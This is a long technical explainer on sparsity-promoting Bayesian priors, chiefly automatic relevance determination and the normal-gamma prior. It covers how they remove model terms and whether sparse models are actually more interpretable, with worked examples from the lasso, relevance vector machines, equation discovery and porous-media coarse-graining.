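# Sparsity-promoting priors as a route to explainable models: the normal-gamma and automatic relevance determination priors

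## What a sparsity-promoting prior is and why it might make a model explainable

In Bayesian statistics, a sparsity-promoting prior is an assumption that most of a model's coefficients are zero or close to it. Statisticians use such priors partly to improve prediction, since a model with hundreds of free coefficients easily fits the noise in its data, and partly because a model that depends on five inputs should be easier to explain than one that depends on a hundred. The normal-gamma and automatic relevance determination (ARD) priors are both examples.

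*Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (Tibshirani, 1996) models the level of prostate-specific antigen, a blood protein that doctors use as a marker of cancer, in men about to have prostate surgery. The model multiplies each of eight clinical measures, including age, cancer volume and prostate weight, by a coefficient and adds up the results. Ordinary least squares, which picks the coefficients that minimise squared prediction error, keeps all eight terms. The lasso also caps the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and it kept three terms: cancer volume, prostate weight and invasion of the seminal vesicles. A urologist can keep three terms in mind and question each one. But when Tibshirani refitted the model to 200 resampled versions of the data, the middle 90% of the estimates for prostate weight included zero, so that term was in doubt.

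Engineers who want to recover a system's equation of motion from measurements list hundreds of candidate functions and look for the few that belong in the equation. Rudy and Sapsis (2020), in *Sparse Methods for Automatic Relevance Determination*, study ARD with that use in mind.

### One coefficient at a time

Suppose least squares estimates the coefficient β of a single model term as b, with a standard error of 1. This means that b would vary around the true β with a standard deviation of 1 across repeated datasets. In a Bayesian analysis, the prior is the probability distribution that the analyst assigns to β before seeing the data. Suppose the prior is normal with mean zero and variance v. The variance determines how far from zero β is likely to be under the prior. If v = 1, β is unlikely to be above 2 or below −2, and if v = 0, β is exactly zero.

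Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which is the probability of the data for each possible β, and rescales the product so that the probabilities add up to one. The result is the posterior, the distribution of β once the data are in. Here it is again normal, with

posterior mean = b × v / (v + 1)

posterior variance = v / (v + 1)

For b = 4 and v = 1, the posterior mean is 2 and the standard deviation is about 0.7. The prior has pulled the estimate halfway to zero. Statisticians call this pull shrinkage. The shrinkage factor, 1/(v + 1), is the fraction of b removed, and at v = 9 it is only a tenth.

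The rescaling constant is the marginal likelihood, or evidence, which is the probability of the data averaged over all values of β that the prior allows. For one coefficient, it equals the height at b of a normal curve with mean zero and variance v + 1.

| Prior variance v | Posterior mean if b = 4 | Marginal likelihood if b = 4 | Marginal likelihood if b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.352 |
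| 1 | 2.00 | 0.005 | 0.265 |
| 9 | 3.60 | 0.057 | 0.125 |
| 99 | 3.96 | 0.037 | 0.040 |

For the estimate of 4, a prior variance of 9 gives the highest marginal likelihood of the four values. Variances of 0 and 1 make the observation very unlikely, while a variance of 99 spreads the probability so widely that little of it falls near 4. For the estimate of 0.5, the marginal likelihood is highest at a variance of 0 and falls as the variance increases.

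The marginal likelihood penalizes flexibility that the data do not require. *Rethinking Bayesian Learning for Data Analysis* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2022) gives an approximation for broad normal priors, in which the log marginal likelihood is the log likelihood of the best fit minus, for each coefficient, half the log of the number of observations. With 1,000 observations, a coefficient has to raise the log likelihood by about 3.5 to increase the marginal likelihood.

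### Why one shared variance removes nothing

Suppose that 5 of 100 candidate terms have real effects and 95 have none. (These proportions come from a comparison in Griffin and Brown's *Inference with normal-gamma prior distributions in regression problems* (2010).) The terms are scaled so that every least-squares estimate has a standard error of 1, and they are uncorrelated, so the one-coefficient formulas apply to each term separately. Noise alone will put the estimates for about four of the 95 empty terms above 2 or below −2, so even with clean data the reader can't reliably tell from the raw estimates which terms have real effects.

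Ridge regression, a standard remedy for noisy estimates, is equivalent to giving all 100 coefficients the same normal prior with one shared variance. If the five real effects all equal 4, the squared estimates average about 1.8 (around 17 for each real term and 1 for each empty one), and the shared variance that maximises the marginal likelihood is 1.8 − 1 = 0.8. Ridge therefore multiplies every estimate by 0.8/1.8, or 0.44. This shrinks a real effect estimated at 4 to 1.8 and an empty term estimated at 0.5 to 0.2, but it leaves all 100 terms in the model.

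No other shared variance would sort the terms either, as a formula in Griffin and Brown's paper shows. For a term whose estimate b has standard error 1, the shrinkage factor under any prior is the slope of the log marginal likelihood at b, divided by −b. With a normal prior of variance v, the log marginal likelihood is a parabola in b with slope −b/(v + 1), so the shrinkage factor is 1/(v + 1), which does not depend on b. Ridge therefore shrinks an estimate of 0.5 by the same fraction as an estimate of 40. To shrink small estimates hard and leave large ones nearly unchanged, a prior needs a sharper peak at zero and heavier tails than any single normal curve has.

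Tibshirani objected that ridge regression sets no coefficient to zero and so "does not give an easily interpretable model". Rudy and Sapsis add that ridge's behaviour depends on the units of measurement. If a distance is recorded in metres instead of kilometres, its coefficient becomes a thousand times smaller, so a shared prior that shrank it heavily before now barely shrinks it.

### A separate variance for every coefficient

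The ARD and normal-gamma priors both address this problem by giving each coefficient its own prior variance, while keeping the prior normal with mean zero. In the example, a variance of 9 for each of the five real terms and 0 for the other 95 would shrink an estimate of 4 for a real term to 3.6 and remove the rest. The analyst does not know in advance which five terms are real and has to infer the variances from the same data, hoping that most end up near zero.

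With ARD, the analyst usually picks the variances that maximise the marginal likelihood, and the last column of the table shows how the best variance for a term can be zero. With the normal-gamma prior, the analyst gives each variance a gamma distribution, which can pile up near zero and still have a long tail, and averages over the possible variances. Mixing normal curves of different widths produces the peak and the heavy tails that ridge lacks. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with two coefficients and a double-exponential prior, one of the simplest such mixtures. More of the probability lies along the axes, where one coefficient is zero and the other can be large.

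In Griffin and Brown's normal-gamma prior, each coefficient has its own variance, which follows a gamma distribution. Textbooks use the same name for a different prior, a joint distribution for the mean and precision (one divided by the variance) of a normal distribution. In that prior, the precision has a gamma distribution and the mean, given the precision, has a normal one. Christen (2024) works through the version for linear regression, where a single noise precision applies to the whole model. Statisticians like the textbook prior because the posterior has the same mathematical form, which makes it easy to compute, but the prior does not single out a few terms.

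Some users of ARD put a gamma distribution on each coefficient's precision, as in *A physics-aware, probabilistic machine learning framework for coarse-graining high-dimensional systems* (2019). Averaging over a gamma-distributed precision yields a Student's t prior, which differs from the prior produced by a gamma-distributed variance. When a paper uses the term "normal-gamma", it helps to check whether the gamma distribution applies to a variance or a precision, and whether there is one for each coefficient or one for the whole model. A term being removed from the model has a variance near zero and therefore a very large precision. Cheng and colleagues at one point write that the variances of such terms become very large, but they must mean the precisions.

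### From few terms to an explanation

Papers often link sparsity to explanation with only the word "hence". Tibshirani wrote that the lasso sets some coefficients to exactly zero "and hence gives interpretable models". In *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning*, Rowan and Doostan (2025) review work on discovering equations from data and quote a later paper that describes its models as "sparse and hence interpretable". The 2019 coarse-graining paper uses its ARD prior to induce sparsity and describes priors that "promote interpretability of the results" as desirable.

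That "hence" depends on three claims: that the prior yields few active terms, that these are the terms with real effects, and that people understand the shorter model better.

A sparsity-promoting prior does not guarantee a model with few terms. Griffin and Brown describe their prior as shrinking many coefficients very close to zero, which still leaves them in the model. Rudy and Sapsis show that ARD needs an extra penalty or a cut-off to give a really short list of terms.

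A good fit also doesn't guarantee that the surviving terms are the right ones. Rudy and Sapsis prove that, for uncorrelated candidates, ARD's coefficients converge to the true values as the noise vanishes, but the expected number of false inclusions (terms kept although their true coefficient is zero) stays the same. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, advise against interpreting the coefficients if small changes in the data change which of them are non-zero. By that standard, Tibshirani's urologist should have hesitated to interpret the prostate-weight term.

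Only experiments with people can settle whether they understand a sparse model better. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations. They still regard such experiments as the gold standard, and they warn that how plausible an explanation seems to people need not match how faithful it is to the model. Large comparisons tend not to include experiments with people. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets, using sparsity and tree size as stand-ins for interpretability because many aspects of it depend on human judgement. That is sensible for a benchmark, but it assumes that sparse models are easier to understand and so provides no evidence that they are.

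### What people mean by "interpretable"

Understanding a model can mean several things, and a short list of terms helps with some of them more than with others.

A person may want to predict the model's output for a new input, which researchers call simulation. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives a strict form, in which a person should be able to step through every calculation in reasonable time. Sparsity has its clearest advantage here, because a linear model with five active terms requires only five multiplications and a sum, while one with a hundred requires a calculator and more time. Lipton notes that a linear model with enough terms may therefore be less transparent than a compact neural network. Murdoch and colleagues give an example that is easy to simulate, a model of stroke risk that consists of seven if-then statements and was fitted to the records of 12,586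 patients.

A person may instead want to read each part of the model separately, for instance to see which way a given input moves the prediction and by how much. Lipton calls this decomposability, and Billa and colleagues list the lasso under decomposability and decision trees under simulation. This requires inputs that mean something to the reader, which no prior can supply. Reading the parts separately can also mislead. In Lipton's example, flu vaccination may show a positive or a negative association with flu risk depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity. A sparsity-promoting prior that drops those indicators therefore changes the meaning of the vaccination term it keeps.

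Knowing the mechanism, or why the outcome depends on the inputs as it does, requires more than a readable model. Murdoch and colleagues describe a model of pneumonia deaths, built from 14,199 patients, whose terms doctors could inspect one by one. The term for asthma lowered the predicted risk of death because hospitals had treated asthmatic patients more aggressively and the treatment worked, not because asthma protects against pneumonia. The term described the data accurately, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to admit would have sent the wrong people home. Being able to read the term let the researchers notice the problem, but they needed their knowledge of medicine to explain it.

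Physical scientists disagree about how much this sense should count. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) defines interpretability as understanding the structure and inner workings of the model, and adds practical conditions such as whether others can query the model, see its code and retrain it. Rowan and Doostan want an account of the physical system, and argue that understanding the mechanism should be the test. They also argue that sparsity does not always help, and that an interpretable discovery may not be possible where prior knowledge is lacking. One group whose work they review includes in its library only expressions with a known physical meaning, so any term that remains after fitting already has an interpretation. Much of the explanation then comes from the analyst's choice of candidate terms before fitting.

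## Deciding which parts of the model should be sparse

The analyst can place an ARD or normal-gamma prior on the coefficients of input variables, candidate functions, training examples or features of a simplified model. A model that is sparse in one of these can be dense in the others.

### Input variables

A doctor with many measurements usually wants to know which of them matter. In a linear model each input has one coefficient, but in a neural network it feeds many weights. The physicist David MacKay gave all the weights from one input a shared prior variance, so that a variance near zero switches off the whole input. *Sparsity by Default* (Cai, 2026) traces automatic relevance determination (ARD) to this idea and reports that MacKay used it to win a 1993 energy-prediction competition with about 150 entrants.

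Cai's survey concerns Gaussian processes, which place a prior on a whole function and have no coefficient for each input. Each input has a lengthscale instead, which is roughly the distance the input must move before the function changes much. The prior correlation between the function's values at two points is a product with one factor per input:

factor = exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

Here d is the difference between the two points in that input and ℓ is the input's lengthscale. Cai simulated 120 observations that depended on only one of two inputs. Maximising the marginal likelihood gave lengthscales of about 1.7 for the relevant input and 140 for the irrelevant one. For two points that differ by 2 in both inputs, the factors are 0.50 and 0.9999. The relevant input halves the correlation, while the irrelevant one barely changes it, so the fitted function is nearly flat along the irrelevant input.

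A very large lengthscale therefore shows that the fitted function does not use an input, but moderate lengthscales do not rank the remaining inputs by importance. Piironen and Vehtari (2015), in *Projection predictive model selection for Gaussian processes*, simulated a response as the sum of eight sine curves, one for each of eight inputs. They scaled the curves so that every input contributed the same variance, but some curves were almost straight over the range of the data and others went through a full wave. The usual ARD score, the inverse of the lengthscale, partly measured curvature, so it made the inputs with nearly straight curves look far less important than those with wavy ones. When they instead left out one input at a time and measured how much the predictions changed, all eight scored about the same.

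### Candidate functions in a library

To get an equation that shows how the relevant inputs affect the output, the analyst puts the prior on the coefficients of a library of candidate functions, such as powers, products and derivatives of the measured quantities. The best-known method that uses such a library, sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics (SINDy), regresses a system's rate of change on the library and keeps a few terms.

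Sparse regression gives the reader a formula, but the formula can contain only terms from the library of candidates. *Data-driven multi-species heat flux closures for two-stream-unstable plasmas with nonlinear sparse regression* (2025) describes a common procedure in which the analyst fits all the candidates, drops the least important, refits, and repeats until one term is left. This produces a series of equations that become shorter but less accurate. The user must choose the library, and the paper warns that this choice "can be highly nontrivial".

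The analyst also has to decide how many terms to keep. *Neuro-Symbolic Operator for Interpretable and Generalizable Characterization of Complex Piezoelectric Systems* (2025) models materials that deform under a voltage. A strict threshold left two terms in each equation, a looser one left three, and the loosest left nine. The nine-term equations were more accurate, but the paper calls them "not interpretable owing to the large number of terms" and does not print them. It treats the three-term version as the best compromise. The paper judges interpretability by length alone, but an engineer might find nine familiar terms easier to use than three unfamiliar ones.

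### Training points: the relevance vector machine

The relevance vector machine, which Tipping (2001), in *Sparse Bayesian Learning and the Relevance Vector Machine*, describes in full, is sparse in a way that helps this kind of reader very little. Its predictions have the form

prediction at x = w₀ + w₁K(x, x₁) + … + w_N K(x, x_N)

where x₁ to x_N are the training points. K is a kernel function, typically a bump that is highest when x is close to the training point and fades with distance. With 100 training points the model has 101 weights, enough to reproduce the noise exactly.

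Tipping put an ARD prior on the weights. Fitting the model set many of them to zero, which removed the corresponding training points from the formula. Tipping called the remaining points relevance vectors.

The natural comparison was with the support vector machine, a leading method at the time, whose predictions have the same form. It also keeps only some training points, but the number typically grows in proportion to the size of the training set. On 100 noise-free points from the curve sin(x)/x, the support vector machine kept 36 points, while the relevance vector machine kept 9 and had a smaller maximum error (0.0070 against 0.0100). With noise added, they kept 29 and 6 points, and the relevance vector machine was again more accurate.

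Across five regression benchmarks, its error was on average 14% lower than the support vector machine's, with 15% as many points. Across eight classification benchmarks its error was 8% higher, with 17% as many points. Five of the eight show how much the saving varied:

| Classification dataset | Training points | Error, support vector machine | Error, relevance vector machine | Points kept, support vector machine | Points kept, relevance vector machine |
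|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pima diabetes | 200 | 20.1% | 19.6% | 109 | 4 |
| Breast cancer | 200 | 26.9% | 29.9% | 116.7 | 6.3 |
| German credit | 700 | 22.6% | 22.2% | 411.2 | 12.5 |
| Handwritten digits | 7,291 | 4.4% | 5.1% | 2,540 | 316 |
| Titanic | 150 | 22.1% | 23.0% | 93.7 | 65.3 |

(Fractions arise because Tipping averaged most results over repeated runs.)

The diabetes model needs only four of 200 patients, but it bases each prediction on a new patient's distance from those four across all eight medical measurements at once. A doctor can't tell from the four weights which measurements matter, or whether a higher value of any of them raises the risk. As Cai points out, this kind of ARD selects which data points to keep, while ARD on the inputs identifies the inputs that matter.

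The four patients may not be typical cases for the doctor to learn from. Tipping found that relevance vectors tend to lie away from the boundary between the classes and look more "prototypical" than support vectors, but he warned against treating either location as correct. In a two-dimensional example with artificial data, the model kept four points, and at least one lay well on the wrong side of the boundary, so it would be misleading to treat it as typical of its class.

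Giving each input its own scale can identify which inputs matter, as another of Tipping's experiments shows. The benchmark has ten inputs, five of which have no effect on the output. The standard relevance vector machine kept about 59 of 240 training points, and its error of 2.80 was hardly better than the support vector machine's 2.92. Tipping then gave each input its own scale inside the kernel and chose the scales by maximising the marginal likelihood, much as Cai did with lengthscales. The scales of the five irrelevant inputs became very small, the error dropped to 0.27, and the model needed only about 12 points. The computation was so heavy that Tipping ran it on only this one benchmark, and the gains in other individual experiments were generally smaller.

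A smaller example combines all three choices. Tipping fitted the model to 100 noisy observations of sin(x₁)/x₁ + 0.1x₂. Alongside the kernel functions, the library included five plain ones: x₁, x₂, their squares and their product. The fit gave x₂ a weight of 0.102 and the other four plain functions a weight of zero. Inside the kernel, the scale for x₁ was about 500 times the scale for x₂. The model used eight functions, against 75 for the support vector machine, and had about a quarter of the error. A reader can see that x₂ has a linear effect with a slope of about 0.1 and that the rest is a curve in x₁ alone. The prior on training points did not make this reading possible until Tipping added terms that a person would name.

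### Features of a simplified description

In some problems, the raw inputs are too numerous to interpret individually. *A physics-aware, probabilistic machine learning framework for coarse-graining high-dimensional systems*, by Grigo and Koutsourelakis, predicts the pressure in a fluid seeping through a porous material with randomly placed solid grains. An image of the material has 65,536 pixels, and one full simulation takes about 25 minutes, not counting the hours or days needed to prepare its mesh. A faster method divides the material into a few large cells, often 16, gives each cell a single permeability (how easily fluid passes through it), and solves a much simpler equation in about a millisecond.

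The hard part is getting from the pixels to the permeabilities. Grigo and Koutsourelakis listed 150 candidate features that specialists already use to describe such materials, including the fraction of open space, the area of contact between solid and fluid, and the distances between grains. The logarithm of each cell's permeability is a weighted sum of these features plus noise. They put an ARD prior on the weights because they wanted interpretable results and had few simulations to learn from. All cells share one prior variance per feature, so a feature is active either everywhere or nowhere, although its weight can differ from cell to cell.

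With 128 training simulations, five of the 150 features were active. The first was a constant, and the second was the logarithm of a formula from the theory of mixed materials that approximates their overall permeability. The third was the squared area of contact between solid and fluid. The last two were the probabilities that a randomly placed line lies entirely in the fluid, for two different line lengths, which describe how well the open spaces connect. Specialists would expect contact area and connectivity to govern seepage, so the selection makes physical sense, and they can check it against existing theory.

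The model also predicted well, accounting for 93% of the variation in pressure in new materials and 86% to 89% when the flow conditions at the edges differed from those in training. But the number of active features grew with the number of training simulations, so training on more than 128 simulations might have added to the five. If the 150 features had been unnamed outputs of a neural network, the same prior could still have selected five, but the specialist would have had no named features to check.

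### Short equations and known mechanisms

Candidates in equation discovery often have no such pedigree. Rowan and Doostan argue that researchers in this field mistake short equations for ones that people understand. All sixteen papers they classify treat sparsity as part of what makes a model interpretable, but only two also consider the physical mechanism behind the terms.

In one example from the literature, a force F pushes on the free end of a beam and moves it a distance u. Sparse regression returns u = aF − bF². Anyone trained in mechanics recognises the two terms as an elastic response and a stiffening effect, but already knew about both and learns only their sizes. Now suppose that F is hours of study and u is a test score. The equation is just as short, but nobody can say what mechanism either term describes. It also predicts that u starts to fall once F exceeds a/(2b). An engineer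 would dismiss this fall as an artefact of the fit, but a teacher could not easily tell whether it was an artefact or an effect of overwork.

Another of their examples compares two discovered formulas. One describes the concentration of a substance in a fluid. Most of its terms represent known processes, such as the flow carrying the substance along, the substance spreading out, and a chemical reaction. The remaining term multiplies the concentration by the size of its gradient, and no known process produces it. The other formula gives the energy stored in a stretched rubber-like material. It combines logarithms and exponentials with eleven fitted constants, yet Rowan and Doostan call it interpretable because stored energy has a definite role in the theory of materials. They define a model in physical science as interpretable if people can derive it from basic physical principles, or if it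 is an empirical part of a model that can be derived this way.

This definition is lenient on the rubber formula, because knowing that a number is a stored energy does not show how it changes as the material stretches. Rowan and Doostan admit that nobody could see this by inspecting the formula. The name "stored energy" therefore does not help a reader predict the model's output (simulation).

The researchers whom Rowan and Doostan criticise often cite Kepler, whose three laws of planetary motion are short and accurate. Rowan and Doostan use the same example against them, pointing out that nobody could explain why the laws held until Newton derived them from gravity, about 70 years after Kepler published them in 1619. Vinuesa, Brunton (one of the creators of SINDy) and Mengaldo (2026) defend the more usual view in *Explainable AI*. They write that parsimonious models "tend to be more interpretable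 by design" and generalise better because they isolate the main mechanisms. They value Kepler's ellipses, though less accurate than Ptolemy's system, because the ellipses exposed a simpler structure on which later science could build.

Rowan and Doostan concede that sparsity regularises a fit. They also argue that a short equation leaves "the door open for future interpretation". A physicist might derive a two-term equation from first principles, as Newton did with Kepler's laws, but is very unlikely to derive the formula inside a deep neural network. Rowan and Doostan doubt that this benefit extends to empirical relations such as the rubber formula, since nobody expects to derive those.

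They also consider the objection that an unfamiliar term is probably unphysical and that the analyst should discard it. They answer that an analyst who accepts only terms with a known meaning can never discover anything new.

Vinuesa and colleagues also say that a complicated model is explainable if its job is to represent one well-defined physical quantity, as Rowan and Doostan argue for stored energy. The two sides still disagree about short equations with an unfamiliar term, and there is not much experience to go on. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) notes that the successes of equation discovery cluster around isolated physical systems whose equations scientists already knew. However, Vinuesa and colleagues list new models of turbulence, plasmas and other systems. On the evidence so far, it is safer to treat an unfamiliar term as a question for further research than as an explanation.

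### Choosing terms that mean something to the reader

Before fitting, the analyst can ask an intended reader what each candidate stands for. If the reader can explain them all, any selection will be readable, but the method can only confirm mechanisms that somebody already knows. If the aim is discovery, the library has to keep some unfamiliar candidates, and the analyst should describe any selected ones as unexplained.

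The prior should also go on quantities that are plausibly mostly zero. When engineers look for damage in a building, the change in stiffness since an earlier inspection should be zero almost everywhere, because damage is usually local. A prior that pulls stiffness itself towards zero would make no sense, since every part of a building has some stiffness. *Hierarchical sparse Bayesian learning* (2015) puts its prior on the losses of stiffness, so each active term is a place that an inspector can visit. *Bayesian Learning in Structural Dynamics* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) reviews many such methods, including one that located fractured welds in a 15-storey steel-frame building and estimated their severity. The choice of terms matters in a similar way for Kepler's laws, because the orbits are simple ellipses only when the sun is the reference point.

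Coefficients that relate to the same concept should share a prior variance, as do the weights from each input in MacKay's model and the coefficients for each feature across the 16 cells of the porous material. If each cell had selected its own five features, the specialist could have had to interpret 80 different ones.

Finally, the terms need to be different enough to tell apart. Tipping notes that if two candidates are identical on the data, the marginal likelihood depends only on the sum of their prior variances, so it gives no reason to prefer one or drop either. Near-duplicates cause a milder form of the same problem. *Not Every Term Adds New Structure* (2026) proposes a measure of how distinct each term in an equation is from the rest, using only the equation and the observed inputs. It finds that current methods can produce equations that predict as well as known scientific ones but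 have terms that are much harder to tell apart. When two candidates nearly coincide over the range of the data, the analyst can keep the one the reader already knows and drop the other before fitting.

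## How the ARD prior removes terms

The ARD prior on each coefficient is an ordinary normal distribution, which does not by itself produce exact zeros. Terms disappear because the analyst sets the prior variances by maximising the marginal likelihood, and for many terms the best variance is zero.

### One coefficient

Suppose least squares gives an estimate b with standard error s, and the coefficient β has a normal prior with mean zero and variance v. The estimate then varies around zero with variance v + s², because the spread of β and the error of the estimate add up. If T stands for this total, the log marginal likelihood is, apart from a constant,

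−½ log T − b² / (2T)

The expression is highest at T = b². Since v cannot be negative, T cannot fall below s², so the best variance is

v = b² − s² if b is more than s away from zero, and v = 0 otherwise

On average b² exceeds β² by s², so b² − s² is also a natural estimate of β². Putting this v into the formula for the posterior mean, b × v / (v + s²), gives the ARD estimate:

b − s²/b if the term survives, and 0 otherwise

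| Estimate b (s = 1) | Best prior variance | Fraction removed | ARD estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | all | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 44% | 0.83 |
| 5 | 24 | 4% | 4.8 |

ARD deletes the small estimate and barely changes the large one, which ridge regression could not do with any shared variance.

Möderl, Leitinger and Fleury (2025), in *General Pruning Criteria for Fast SBL*, explain why the cut-off falls at exactly one standard error. Plotted against β, the likelihood is a bell curve centred on b with standard deviation s. A prior variance of zero puts all the prior's weight on β = 0, so the marginal likelihood is the height of the curve there. Widening the prior slightly replaces that height with an average of the heights on either side of zero. This average is higher than the height at zero if the curve bends upwards there, and lower if it bends downwards. A bell curve bends downwards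 within one standard deviation of its centre and upwards beyond that, so the term stays when b = 1.5 and goes when b = 0.5. For a single coefficient with normal noise, any symmetric prior whose width the analyst can scale, not only a normal one, gives the same cut-off under mild conditions.

ARD's threshold of one standard error is lenient. Statistical tests of a coefficient usually require about two, and roughly a third of terms with a true coefficient of zero will exceed one by chance. ARD is also overconfident about the terms it removes. When v = 0, the posterior puts all its probability on zero, even though an estimate of 0.8 with a standard error of 1 is compatible with a true coefficient of 2.

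### Many coefficients and the Occam penalty

In a linear model with many terms, let y be the list of N observations, and let x₁, x₂ and so on be the columns of values that the candidate terms take on the data. Each coefficient has its own prior variance, v₁, v₂ and so on, and the noise has variance σ². If the analyst averages over the coefficients, the observations are jointly normal with mean zero and covariance matrix

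C = σ²I + v₁x₁x₁ᵀ + v₂x₂x₂ᵀ + …

This matrix records how strongly each pair of observations should vary together. The noise spreads the expected data equally in all directions, and each term adds spread along its own column. The log marginal likelihood is

−½ (yᵀC⁻¹y + log|C| + N log 2π)

ARD chooses the variances that minimize the sum of the first two parts. The fit part, yᵀC⁻¹y, is small when the observations lie well within the range the model predicts. The other part, log |C|, grows with the volume of the region over which the model spreads its probability.

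For example, suppose there are two observations, 3 and 0, with a noise variance of 1. One candidate term has the column (1, 0), which points in the same direction as the data, and another has the column (0, 1), which is at right angles to the data.

| Model | Fit part | Log-determinant part | Sum (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Aligned term, variance 8 | 1 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
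| Term at right angles, variance 8 | 9 | 2.2 | 11.2 |

The marginal likelihood is a probability distribution over possible datasets and has to add up to one, so a model that could produce many different datasets gives each of them less probability. This penalty is the same for both terms. The aligned term improves the fit by more than enough to outweigh it, while the other term doesn't improve the fit, so its best variance is zero. Statisticians call this an Occam penalty, after the principle of preferring simple explanations, and the analyst does not have to add it by hand or tune its strength.

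Faul and Tipping, in *Analysis of Sparse Bayesian Learning*, showed that the one-coefficient rule carries over to this model when the analyst holds all the other variances fixed. Let C′ be the matrix C without the contribution of the term in question, whose column is x, and compute

S = xᵀC′⁻¹x and Q = xᵀC′⁻¹y

Q measures how well the term explains what the other terms leave unexplained, and S measures how much the term widens the spread. The best variance is (Q² − S)/S² if Q² > S, and zero otherwise. This is b² − s² again, with the estimate b = Q/S and its standard error s = 1/√S. Each variance has only one maximum, and when it lies at zero, the term has left the model completely. Earlier simulations could not confirm this because they ran out of numerical precision as the variances shrank.

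The estimate and standard error now depend on which other terms are in the model. Suppose two candidates, A and B, have columns of length 1 with a correlation of 0.9, and the noise variance is 1. Fitted alone, A has an estimate of 5 and B has one of 4.5, so ARD would keep either. Once A is in the model with its best variance of 24, B's estimate drops to 0.8, its standard error rises to 2.1, and ARD removes it. If the fit starts with B instead, the rule adds A at the next step and then drops B. B's removal means only that it adds little once A is present, not that it is unrelated to the outcome.

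The rule is exact for one variance at a time, but ARD estimates all the variances from the same data. Xiao and Slock (2026), in *Large-System Analysis of Sparse Bayesian Learning*, analyse problems with random candidate columns and more coefficients than observations. They find that re-estimating the variances feeds back on each coefficient, and that this effect does not vanish as the problem grows. (Sparse Bayesian learning is the usual name for ARD on linear coefficients in signal processing. Engineers there call the maximisation type-II maximum likelihood, as in *Sparse Bayesian Learning Algorithms Revisited* (2026).)

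### Updating the variances step by step

No formula gives all the best variances at once, so software repeats a cycle. The two classic versions are expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method for models with unobserved quantities, and a faster scheme from MacKay:

1. Start with a positive prior variance for every coefficient and a guess at the noise variance.
2. Holding these fixed, compute the posterior mean m and posterior variance p of every coefficient.
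3. Give each coefficient a new prior variance. EM sets it to m² + p. MacKay's scheme sets it to m²/g, where g = 1 − p/v and v is the old prior variance.
4. Update the noise variance. MacKay's scheme divides the sum of squared residuals by N minus the sum of the g values.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the numbers settle.

The EM rule sets the prior variance to m² + p, the posterior expectation of the squared coefficient, because the prior variance is defined as the expected square of the coefficient. In MacKay's rule, g lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far the data, rather than the prior, determine the coefficient. Step 4 subtracts the g values from N to account for the degrees of freedom used in fitting the coefficients.

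The two rules converge to the same answer for a single coefficient, but at different speeds. In the table, the prior variance starts at 1 and s stays at 1.

| Rule | b = 0.8, after 1 cycle | b = 0.8, after 10 cycles | b = 1.5, after 1 cycle | b = 1.5, after 10 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 0.66 | 0.18 | 1.06 | 1.24 |
| MacKay | 0.32 | 0.003 | 1.13 | 1.25 |
| Exact answer | 0 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

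For the term that should disappear, MacKay's rule shrinks the variance by a roughly constant factor in each cycle, while EM slows down as the variance gets smaller. Neither reaches zero in a finite number of cycles, so the software needs a cutoff for removing terms. In regression, Tipping deleted a term when its g fell below the computer's rounding error, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. If an analyst stops EM early, terms that would eventually be removed may still look active.

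EM never lowers the marginal likelihood. MacKay's rule has no such guarantee, although Tipping never saw it lower the marginal likelihood. Wipf and Nagarajan, in *A New View of Automatic Relevance Determination*, point out that both methods can't bring back a term once its prior variance is zero. Its posterior mean and variance are then also zero, so the next cycle returns zero again, even if restoring the term would raise the marginal likelihood. Faul and Tipping's formula avoids this because it also works for terms outside the model. An algorithm based on it can start with almost no terms and add, update or delete one at a time. With many candidates, it also takes much less computing time than EM or MacKay's rule, whose time per full cycle grows with the cube of the number of terms. However, Wipf and Nagarajan warn that changing one term at a time can make the search more likely to get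 stuck at a local optimum when candidates outnumber observations.

### The gamma hyperprior and its flat limit

Tipping presented ARD as part of a larger Bayesian model, in which the variances have a prior of their own, known as a hyperprior. Each precision, 1/v, has a gamma distribution with a shape parameter a and a rate parameter r. As noted earlier, averaging over the precision gives the coefficient a Student's t prior, which has a peak at zero and heavy tails:

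p(β) ∝ (r + β²/2)^−(a + ½)

Tipping mostly set a and r to zero. This makes the hyperprior flat on a logarithmic scale, so the analyst favours no particular order of magnitude and the predictions do not depend on the units of measurement. The coefficient's prior becomes

p(β) ∝ 1/|β|

This function gives the same weight to the interval from 1 to 10 as to the interval from 10 to 100 or from 0.1 to 1. Since there are infinitely many such intervals between 1 and 0, the total weight near zero is infinite. A prior with infinite total weight is called improper. Improper priors are often usable because multiplying by the likelihood can make the total finite, but here the total stays infinite. For an estimate of 5 with a standard error of 1, the likelihood at β = 0 is about four millionths of its peak, but any positive likelihood there leaves the total infinite. Averaging over the variances therefore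 gives no valid posterior, however strong the evidence for the effect.

Dixit and Roy (2020), in *Posterior Impropriety of some Sparse Bayesian Learning Models*, proved this for the relevance vector machine, the version of ARD that selects training points. With r = 0, a proper posterior requires a to lie between −½ and 0. This rules out Tipping's choice of a = 0, as well as a = 1, which corresponds to a hyperprior that is flat in the precision itself. Dixit and Roy note that simulations from an improper posterior can look reasonable, so whether the posterior is proper has to be checked mathematically.

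ARD avoids the difficulty by plugging in the variances that maximise the marginal likelihood instead of averaging over them. Once the variances are fixed, the prior on each coefficient is an ordinary normal distribution and the posterior is proper. Dixit and Roy accept predictions made this way but object to describing them as the result of a full Bayesian model with flat hyperpriors. Their objection weakens Tipping's defence that the maximising variances give nearly the same predictions as sampling from the full posterior, because with flat hyperpriors there is no full posterior to sample from.

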